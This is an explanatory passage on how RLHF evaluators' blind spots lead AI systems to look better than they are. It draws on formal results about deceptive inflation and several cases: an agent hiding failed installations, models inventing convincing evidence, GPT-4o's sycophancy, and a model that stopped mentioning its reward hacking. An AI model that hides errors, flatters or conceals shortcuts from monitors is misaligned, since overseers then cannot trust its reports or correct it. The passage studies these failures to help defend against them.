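The evaluator chooses between records by the Boltzmann formula, using $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the values. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ (apart from a constant) and treats it as the true return. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, but the person wants the one with the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$.

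A run can look better or worse than it was. The *overestimation error* and the *underestimation error* measure by how much:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Writing $\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$ for the averages of these errors under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with another:

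- *Deceptive inflation* means that $\bar{E}^{+}$ is higher and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher. The policy looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification* means that $\bar{E}^{-}$ is lower and $J$ is lower. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the agent gave up something of value to achieve this.

One example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor explaining last week's work. The student could explain it in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. By spending the whole hour on it, the student shows the advisor more about how hard they worked, but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

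The theorem compares the best-looking policy, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, with the truly best one, $\pi^*$. It assumes that chance plays no part in what the evaluator sees of a given run. If $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is not truly best and $\pi^*$ is not among the best-looking policies, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with $\pi^*$. The proof is short. How a policy looks equals how good it is, plus any overestimation, minus any underestimation:

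$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse, $\bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$ must be larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ than for $\pi^*$. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

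Neither definition mentions intent, so the theorem applies whether or not the agent knows it is being watched. The theorem covers only the case where the best-looking policy differs from the best policy, and it doesn't prove that this case occurs. The two would be the same if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about it, because the evaluator could then work out the policy's average return without observing anything. But people who rate a model during training cannot know what policy the training will produce.

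Overestimation does not by itself mean that the agent chose badly. Lang and colleagues construct some cases in which the best action looks better than it is, and others in which training leads the agent to choose a poor action that looks worse than it is. In one of the cases with a poor choice, the evaluator can't distinguish the best action from a terrible one and so marks it down, and the agent learns to take a mediocre action instead.

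### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example resembles the Python case. An agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software that needs those drivers to run calculations on a graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent can add a few characters to the installation command that discard any error message, but a successful installation still appears in the log.

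Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$ because the person dislikes being left uninformed. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let $h$ be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see such a log.

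| After installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return as it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Nothing | $1$ | $1 - h(5+r)$ |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Nothing | $-4-r$ | $1 - h(5+r)$ |
| CUDA fails and the log records the error | An error | $-4$ | $-4$ |
| CUDA installs | A success | $11$ | $11$ |

The first two rows look alike, so both get the average of their true returns, weighted by the suspicion $h$: $h(-4-r) + (1-h) \times 1 = 1 - h(5+r)$.

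Hiding errors and logging them lead to different results only when the installation fails. Hiding pays if silence then looks better than an honest error:

$$1 - h(5+r) > -4, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If $r$ is 1, the agent benefits from hiding a failure unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals one. An evaluator who is 80% sure still slightly prefers the silent log to a certain failure, because there is a 20% chance that the agent never tried CUDA. The threshold falls to 50% if $r$ is 5 and to 10% if $r$ is 45. If $r$ is 0, meaning the person doesn't mind hidden errors at all, the agent benefits from hiding a failure if the evaluator has any doubt. The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect the threshold.

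Only a very cynical evaluator would reach 83%. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An agent that hides errors then leaves a silent log in half of its runs, while an agent that stops after the drivers leaves one in every run. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator must believe, before reading the log, that agents hide errors more than ten times as often as they stop early.

With a 50% chance of success, a suspicion of 50% and $r$ equal to 1, the averages are:

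| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Return as it looks | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator even though logging them is the best policy, a failure called deceptive inflation. When Lang and colleagues ran RLHF on a simulated evaluator with these numbers, the agent learned to hide errors. When they varied the suspicion and the penalty, the agent switched to honest logging exactly where the formula predicts.

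More suspicion can make training select a worse policy. Suppose that CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1, but an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure sees it as −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the error has both a true and an apparent return of −2.5, so training selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show the evaluator that it isn't hiding a failure.

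As long as there is some chance that CUDA will install, training favors hiding errors over stopping, no matter how suspicious a log with no message seems. Stopping always leaves the log without a message, while hiding errors does so only when the installation fails and otherwise shows a success.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal log reports only errors, so a log without errors may mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent never tried. A more detailed log would show which happened, but the user doesn't want to read it. The best policy is to install NumPy with the normal log. Training never selects this policy, because skipping NumPy produces the same log without the risk of a visible error. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the detailed log, the agent skips NumPy if the evaluator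 takes a log without errors to mean success with a probability above 30%. Below that, it installs NumPy and produces the detailed log as proof.

These results assume an evaluator who rates records by what they believe happened, but rating them another way would not always help. Suppose an agent can install a genuine program, a worthless look-alike, or nothing, and the genuine installation occasionally fails, leaving nothing installed. The evaluator can't tell the two programs apart. If they prefer seeing a program to seeing nothing, the look-alike scores best because its installation never fails. If they prefer seeing nothing, installing nothing scores best. Lang and colleagues use a case with this structure to show that sometimes no set of ratings can lead standard RLHF to the right action.

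### A robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball

In an early experimental example from 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of its attempts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* recounts that the evaluators sometimes thought the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior.

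All four premises hold here. The viewers judged by what the video seemed to show, the system learned from their judgments, and holding a hand in front of the ball is easier than picking it up. The case shows that training can exploit a blind spot without anyone designing it to, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

Later experiments often replaced the human evaluator with a program. In one from 2024, a language model made a checklist look complete by editing a file, and the simulated evaluator did not see the edit. The researchers had designed the rewards to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what a model will do when cheating is rewarded, but not whether ordinary training rewards cheating.

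### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested ordinary RLHF with real people, comparing models before and after training on two tasks whose right answers they could check.

In the first task, a model read a passage of nearly 4,000 words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the expert-written tests for that problem, 34 on average. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

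Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF. The table shows how the results changed with training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

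| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predictor trained on ratings of the same task | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, predictor trained on general chatbot ratings | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

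In each case, approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the first predictor, evaluators were wrong more often than right. Evaluators were trying at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more.

The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Training also made the programs more tangled and harder to read, so the students had to rely on a few tests. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the expert-written ones. The untrained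 model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the expert-written tests but failed the first test the student tried.

The programming result is less direct evidence about ratings than the other two, because the training used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgments of programs to train a predictor, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The experiment is therefore a fair imitation of training on quick checks.

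A control experiment by Wen and colleagues helps identify the cause. When they trained models on whether their outputs were correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval, which wrong answers could also get, and not from reinforcement learning by itself.

Reading one of the passages at a normal pace would take about 15 minutes, so the three-minute limit guaranteed that evaluators would miss things. Wen and colleagues regard the limit as realistic, since much of the feedback that companies collect comes from anonymous users who may spend a minute on each judgment. The findings apply less to experts with plenty of time, and the study did not test how the effect changes with the evaluators' skill or with larger models.

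### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

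The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits the objection to premise 3, that other rewards can offset the pull of approval, and shows that a developer can weaken that offset without noticing.

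OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem partly because some of them also measured approval. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released it because of the users' response. If users can't see what is wrong with a reply, asking more users whether they like it won't reveal the fault.

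Timing also played a part. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who describes a reckless plan and gets an enthusiastic reply may click thumbs-up immediately and learn only months later that the plan was bad. The Python user who rates the agent before rerunning the program makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

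The episode is useful evidence for the argument because it involved a widely used product and ordinary feedback. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data. Also, not every sycophantic reply exploited a blind spot, since some users may have known they were being flattered and enjoyed it anyway.

### Penalizing the shortcuts that a monitor can see

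A program that scores a model's work can also have blind spots. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking*, or earning reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model lost reward if it wrote openly about doing this.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

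In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

The penalty was not a human rating, so this result does not test premise 1, but it does support the rest of the argument. A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes by solving the task properly or by no longer writing about its shortcuts, and the second takes less effort. If a person later relies on the model's reasoning to check its work, the shortcuts it no longer mentions become that person's blind spot. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

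The result also affects how to interpret reports that models are cheating less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Measured rates of cheating can fall because models cheat less or because they cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Comparing the models' finished work with what they wrote about it, as Google did, can help show which has happened.

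### Exploitation that training selects and exploitation that a system plans

A system can come to exploit a blind spot in two ways. In the first, training *selects* the behavior. The system produces many different outputs, some score higher because of what the evaluator misses, and training makes outputs like those more likely. The system need not represent the reason they score higher. The simulated robot hand almost certainly learned to stop in front of the ball this way, since nothing in its task required it to know that people were watching a video.

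Alternatively, the system may *plan* the behavior. It predicts what the evaluator will believe after each possible action and picks an action because of the belief it will produce. In the installation example, a planning agent would estimate the evaluator's suspicion and hide the error if that suspicion was below the threshold. If training had merely selected the behavior, the agent would hide errors because doing so had been rewarded.

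The two kinds of agent can behave identically during training, and Lang and colleagues' theorem covers both because it concerns what a policy does, not how the agent arrives at it. But they behave differently when circumstances change. If the developer starts inspecting the computer after each run, the agent that learned through selection to hide errors will go on hiding them until new ratings train it out of the habit. The planning agent will stop as soon as it learns of the inspections, and may start again when they end. It can also tailor the false impression to the person, for instance by misleading only users who are unlikely to check.

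Selection is enough to explain most of the evidence so far. Wen and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned to predict the tests people write, because the programs passed tests the models had never seen. But a program that handles only simple inputs will pass almost any simple test, whoever writes it, so the models did not need to predict anything about the students.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs by probing the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. The method did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. That model may not have registered that its programs were wrong, although a probe can also miss information that is there. A detector that works on a model built to deceive may therefore fail on one that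 became misleading through ordinary training.

More recent models are better able to plan. Researchers at OpenAI report an increase in *metagaming*, their term for when a model reasons about how it is being scored or monitored, beyond what the task describes. They observed it in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is harmless in itself, and a model might use it to work out what a badly worded task is meant to measure. But a model has to reason this way before it can deliberately get around its monitors.

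When a model writes this reasoning down, a developer can see that it considered what the evaluator would notice. The OpenAI researchers warn that the reasoning may not stay visible as training continues. Google's run shows one way this could happen, because a penalty on reasoning about the evaluator could teach a model to leave that reasoning out of the text while still acting on it.

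## Correcting feedback with a model of the evaluator's beliefs

Standard RLHF treats a rating as a judgment of what the system did, but the evaluator was rating what they believed it did. If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could attribute the rating to that instead. The simulated robot hand only stopped in front of the ball, but viewers rated it well because they thought it had grasped the ball. Under standard RLHF, those ratings count as evidence that people like to see a hand in front of a ball. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that someone who knew what the viewers believed would conclude that they like grasping, and could then reward actual grasping.

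The same correction applies to the Python user who gives full marks to the message "installation successful". If the user believed the program now worked, the marks are evidence that the user values a working program, which the agent did not deliver.

### What the ratings leave open

Lang and colleagues worked out how much a system can learn in this way if it knows exactly what the evaluator would believe after each observation. Let $BG$ stand for the returns as they look to the evaluator, which are the true returns $G$ averaged using the evaluator's beliefs $B$. The corrected method looks for a return function that would produce these apparent returns, given the evaluator's beliefs. Often more than one will do. With unlimited comparisons, another return function $\tilde{G}$ fits the evaluator's choices as well as the true one if and only if

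$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad \text{where } BG' = 0$$

The constant $c$ doesn't affect which runs the evaluator prefers, because it raises every run equally. $G'$ is a change that averages to zero over the runs the evaluator thinks possible, whatever they have observed. Some reward function must also be able to produce this change by adding up rewards step by step. The set of all such changes is the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine which runs the evaluator prefers.

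The proof starts from the Boltzmann formula, which lets us calculate the difference between two records' apparent returns from how often the evaluator picks one over the other. The choices therefore determine $BG$ up to a constant, but they give no other information about $G$. Since adding $G'$ to $G$ doesn't change $BG$, the choices can't distinguish $G$ from $G + G'$. More ratings of the same kind can't reduce this ambiguity, just as more observations of a person's actions can't separate explanations that predict the same actions.

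The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity. A successful installation is worth 11 and produces the same log whether or not the agent used the trick that discards error messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees a success thinks the agent is equally likely to have used the trick or not. The evaluator would give the same ratings if they valued a success with the trick at 111 and a success without it at −89, because the average is still 11. A system that learned those values would hide errors whenever it could.

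### Four simulated cases

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on their two installation examples, with a simulated evaluator whose exact beliefs were available to the system. They fitted a reward function to the evaluator's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs and then computed the best policy for that reward function. All ten repetitions of each case gave the same policy. The table compares the results with standard RLHF. A "silent log" is one that does not mention the second package.

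| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator makes of a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the evaluator's beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure it hides a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure it hides a failure | Try CUDA and log errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure NumPy installed | Skip NumPy | Install with the normal log | Install with the normal log |
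| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure NumPy installed | Install with the detailed log | Install with the normal log | Install with the normal log |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and the correction found the best policy in three. The theorem predicts both NumPy results. A silent log there means either that NumPy installed or that the agent skipped it, so its rating gives one equation with two unknowns. The other logs supply what is missing, because rewards add up step by step. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, failing to install NumPy without Python is worth −1, and installing Python and then failing at NumPy is worth 0. Python must then be worth 1, and so must a run that installs Python and skips NumPy. If an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success values the silent log at 5.5, the value $x$ of a quiet success follows from

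$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,x = 5.5, \qquad \text{so } x = 6$$

The system now has separate values for two runs that look identical to the evaluator, and it stops skipping NumPy.

No such calculation is possible for CUDA, because no other log shows whether the person minds the error-hiding trick when the installation succeeds. The ambiguity therefore remained in both CUDA cases. In the case with a 10% chance of success, the learned reward function still led to the best policy, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

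The correction can also lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would choose. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which this happens with some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices perfectly. They recommend looking for cautious methods to use when several return functions fit. In the CUDA example, a developer could instead add the agent's commands to the log, so that the evaluator could distinguish successes with the trick from those without it and rate them separately.

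### When the belief model is slightly wrong

A developer will know the evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors do limited damage where there is no ambiguity. If the assumed beliefs differ from the real ones by at most a small amount $\rho$, the inferred return function satisfies

$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \;\le\; \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot K$$

The double bars measure the overall size of a function, and $K$ is a number that depends on the evaluator's real beliefs. This also limits how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one.

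$K$ can be large when the ratings barely determine the values the system is trying to infer. Suppose the NumPy evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, but the system assumes 85%. It solves $0.15 + 0.85x = 5.5$ and estimates the value of a quiet success at about 6.3 instead of 6. An evaluator who is only 10% sure rates the silent log at $0.9 + 0.1 \times 6 = 1.5$. If the system assumes 5%, it solves $0.95 + 0.05x = 1.5$ and gets 11. The system is off by five percentage points both times, but the second error nearly doubles the estimate because the rating depended so little on the value of a quiet success.

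Even so, this is a better guarantee than IRL can offer. Skalse and Abate showed that any error about how a person thinks actions work, however small, can remove the guarantee of a roughly correct reward function. The results differ partly because the bound for ratings assumes no ambiguity, which is rarely true when a system learns from actions alone.

The method also needs a lot of information about the evaluator. The CUDA example has only eight possible runs and five possible logs, so a small table can hold every belief. A real coding session might have thousands of lines of logs and far more possible runs than anyone could list. A reviewer also thinks something like "it works, and it looks safe" rather than considering each possible sequence of commands.

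### Features, true and believed

Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the high-level properties that a person cares about. Each run $s$ has a true strength $t_i(s)$ for each feature $i$. An evaluator who sees $o$ believes the strength to be $b_i(o)$, and values each unit of the feature at $v_i$. The true return and the rating are then

$$G(s) = \sum_i t_i(s)\, v_i \qquad\qquad \text{rating}(o) = \sum_i b_i(o)\, v_i$$

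The two strengths can differ even when the evaluator sees everything. For example, someone can read every line of an attempted proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. The correction depends on the values $v_i$ being the same in both formulas. It therefore assumes that a parent who dislikes scary scenes in a children's story dislikes them equally on pages they skipped.

Lang and Forré give an example about children's stories in which ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 reveal values of −2, 2, 1 and −1. The version below keeps those numbers but uses invented features. A parent skims four stories that an AI has written and rates them according to what they think is in them:

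| Story | Scary scenes | Jokes | Kind acts | Dull stretches | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wolf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| The clown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The parrot | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The parrot story has two jokes and a rating of 4, so a joke is worth 2. The clown story then implies that a dull stretch is worth −1. Using −1 for a dull stretch, we get −2 for a scary scene from the wolf story and 1 for a kind act from the nurse story.

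Suppose the parrot story also has a scary scene on a page that the parent skipped. The parent's values are the same, so the story is really worth 2, not 4. A method that assumes the parent read everything would put a 1 under "scary scenes" for the parrot story. Solving the equations again gives about −1.3 for a scary scene, 2.7 for a joke, 1.7 for a kind act and −1.7 for a dull stretch. The method would then choose a story with two jokes and two scary scenes, which it values at 2.7, over a story with a single kind act, which it values at 1.7. The parent would value the first story at 0 and the second at 1.

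Ratings settle the return of every run if each combination of true strengths that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator sometimes believes in. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ratings leave no ambiguity. The reason this condition works is that the same weights turn ratings into returns:

$$t(s) = \sum_k w_k\, b(o_k) \quad \text{implies} \quad G(s) = \sum_k w_k\, \text{rating}(o_k)$$

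For example, a story with one scary scene and nothing else is the wolf story, minus the clown story, plus half the parrot story as the parent saw it. Its return is therefore $-3 - 1 + 2 = -2$, although the parent never rated such a story. If some possible combination can't be built this way, and nothing else is known about the person's values, then different values could produce the same ratings but a different return for some run.

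### A reviewer who misses vulnerabilities

Lang and Forré also consider a person who reviews an AI's code and may miss its security vulnerabilities. Suppose a working program is worth 2 to the reviewer, and a vulnerability subtracts 10.

| Program | Really vulnerable? | Reviewer thinks it vulnerable? | Rating | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is safe | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| Works, with a subtle vulnerability | Yes | No | 2 | −8 |
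| Works, but prints users' passwords on the screen | Yes | Yes | −8 | −8 |

If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability, only the safe program and the subtly flawed one appear in the data. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is then always zero, so its value is multiplied by zero, and values of −10 and +10 fit the ratings equally well. Even a perfect model of the reviewer's beliefs can't rule out that the reviewer likes vulnerabilities.

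The reviewer sees that the password-printing program works but has a vulnerability, and rates it −8, so the vulnerability must be worth −10. The system can apply this value to the subtle flaw and score that program −8, although the reviewer gave it 2. The reviewer needs to recognize only some vulnerabilities for this to work, which makes the idea attractive for supervising systems that can do things their evaluators cannot check.

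A method that assumes the reviewer saw everything infers from the first two programs that a vulnerability doesn't affect the rating and so is worth 0. Adding the program that prints passwords gives it two programs with the same true features but ratings of 2 and −8. The least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, is their average, −3. That makes a vulnerability worth −5, half its true value. If the reviewer misses nine vulnerabilities for each one they notice, the average rating is 1 and the estimate shrinks to −1, so an insecure program looks better than no program at all.

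These figures assume that the method can use only two features. A large neural network could also learn to tell subtle vulnerabilities from obvious ones. It would then fit the ratings perfectly by giving subtle vulnerabilities a value of 0 and obvious ones −10. An AI trained on its scores would learn to write vulnerabilities that the reviewer can't spot.

A belief model can fail in the same way if it lists "subtle vulnerability" and "obvious vulnerability" as separate features, since the reviewer's rating of the program that prints passwords then gives no evidence about how they value subtle flaws. The correction relies on the assumption that the reviewer objects to vulnerabilities as such. This assumption about the reviewer's values is very plausible, since the reviewer presumably objects because someone could break in, but the ratings alone do not establish it.

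### Translating a person's concepts

"Vulnerability" is the reviewer's concept. An AI may represent the same program quite differently, for instance by which inputs lead to which states of memory. To compute the true strength of the feature, the AI has to find what in its own representation corresponds to the reviewer's concept.

John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the *pointers problem*. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argues that people value things as their own model of the world represents them, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They don't value raw sights and sounds, or care directly about molecules. They also want these things to be real, not merely to believe in them. But a person's model can contain things that don't exist. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, for example, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person.

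Therefore, if an AI tries to help by using the person's model of the world, its predictions will be as bad as the person's, but its own model may not include the things the person values.

Wentworth imagines an AI that learns values by showing someone pictures of possible worlds to rank. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the person notices it only if the pictures include news of mass graves. They rank the genocide worlds with such news low and those without it high, so the AI concludes that they prefer genocides to go unreported. The subtle vulnerability produces the same error, and a belief model could correct it here in the same way, by attributing the high rankings to the person's belief that those worlds were peaceful. But the AI would need "genocide" among its features and a way to tell which worlds contain one.

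Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem, because they would have to predict what each action leads to. Some actions might not fit into their model of the world. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might have made no sense to premodern thinkers.

Lang and Forré show that a system does not need exactly the person's own features. It needs a model that *covers* the person's, meaning one that can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the person's values could produce. This is the case if one fixed matrix $M$ translates the system's feature strengths, $t'$ and $b'$, into the person's:

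$$t(s) = M\,t'(s) \quad \text{for every run } s, \qquad b(o) = M\,b'(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

Suppose a system has separate features for leaked passwords and for *injection flaws*, which let an attacker slip commands into a program's input, while the reviewer has only the concept of a vulnerability. Adding the strengths of the two features gives the strength of the reviewer's concept, so the system's model covers the reviewer's. If the system's model is also complete, the system can use it in place of the reviewer's true model and infer the same returns.

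Adding features to a model makes it more likely to cover the person's features, but the model then needs more varied ratings to be complete. Suppose the reviewer treats all vulnerabilities as one feature, while the system has separate features for leaked passwords and injection flaws. If the reviewer notices leaked passwords but never injection flaws, the ratings determine the value of the reviewer's single feature but not the value of the system's feature for injection flaws. Knowledge about the person can reduce the number of features the model needs. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the person's features are the same for symmetrical situations, and a model that builds in this symmetry is both covering and complete.

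### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts are certain to have counterparts in another's. In practice, different agents' concepts seem to match quite well. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning, and researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks. But these observations don't guarantee that any particular concept will match.

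Their theorem concerns two agents, here a person and an AI, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but each explain them with their own hidden variables. It assumes *mediation*, meaning that once an agent's hidden variables are known, $X_1$ carries no further information about $X_2$. Under this assumption, the person's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's variables if and only if the concept also has *redundancy*, meaning that either set of observations is enough to work it out.

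The temperature of a gas has both properties. Once a gas has settled to an even temperature, measuring either of two distant regions gives the temperature of both, and when that temperature is known, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

The proof is short. Everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, including any redundant concept, must pass through the AI's variables. Conversely, the AI might use $X_1$ itself as its hidden variable, so a concept that is certain to be translatable must be recoverable from $X_1$ alone, and likewise from $X_2$ alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result also holds approximately when the conditions nearly hold.

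Whether a software vulnerability meets the conditions depends on how one divides the observations. A flaw in a single line can't be inferred from the other lines, so dividing a program into two halves gives no guarantee. Dividing the evidence into the source code and the results of a thorough attack might do better, because either could reveal the flaw. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some function translates the concept, while the matrix $M$ requires a linear function.

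### Building the belief model from a language model

Nobody can write down all the features of a real evaluator, so Lang and Forré suggest taking them from the internal activity of a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In outline, a developer would:

1. give the model the complete record of a run and treat its internal activity as the true feature strengths;
2. adapt a copy of the model to believe what the evaluator would believe, show it only what the evaluator saw, and treat its activity as the believed strengths;
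3. find the values that best predict the evaluator's ratings from the believed strengths;
4. apply those values to the true strengths to score the run.

The adapted copy would classify the subtly flawed program as safe, as the reviewer does. If the original model detected the flaw, it would not classify the program as safe, and the score would fall.

Some interpretability work makes this more plausible. *Sparse autoencoders* are small networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into many separate features, a good number of which people can recognize. The translation from activity to features is linear, as covering requires.

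The adapted copy plays the same role as the human simulator in the problem of the diamond and the vault. Researchers working on that problem wanted to avoid a reporter that answered as the owner would. The simulation is useful in this method because it explains the ratings, and the final score comes from the original model. For example, the vault's owner would rate a video of the diamond highly, and the system would attribute this rating to the diamond being safe. It would then check the original model's activity to see whether the diamond really was safe.

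For this to work, the original model must recognize what the evaluator missed, and its internal activity must record this in a form that a linear translation can pick up. The copy must acquire the evaluator's mistakes without changing how it encodes concepts. If the two models encode "this code is safe" differently, values learned from the copy will mean something else when applied to the original. The ratings must also be varied enough. A model's activity can consist of thousands of numbers, and if runs can vary along all of them, completeness requires at least as many different observations. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and did not test it.

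### What raters expect of the agent

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports related experiments on reward learning when some facts, such as a user's beliefs or mood, are hidden from the *system*. A reward model given only the current observation can't distinguish situations that look alike, so the method also gives it the system's estimates of the hidden facts. Whether this improves the learned reward depends on how accurate the estimates are and how much preference data there is. The dependence on accuracy fits the bound on errors in the belief model, although the method does not deal with evaluators' mistakes.

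*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies real people's beliefs about how capable an agent is. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns from this preference and then drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. The rater's preference came from a wrong prediction of how the car would drive, not from a desire for it to take risks.

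To represent this, Dandekar and colleagues change the model in which people judge each step by how close it comes to the best available one. In their version, people judge a step in light of how they expect this particular agent to act afterward, which may be far from perfectly. In their human study, simple interventions that changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities also significantly changed which behavior they preferred. A belief model therefore has to include what the rater thinks of the agent as well as what the rater saw. The CUDA evaluator's suspicion is a belief of this kind, because it depends on how often the evaluator expects agents to hide errors.

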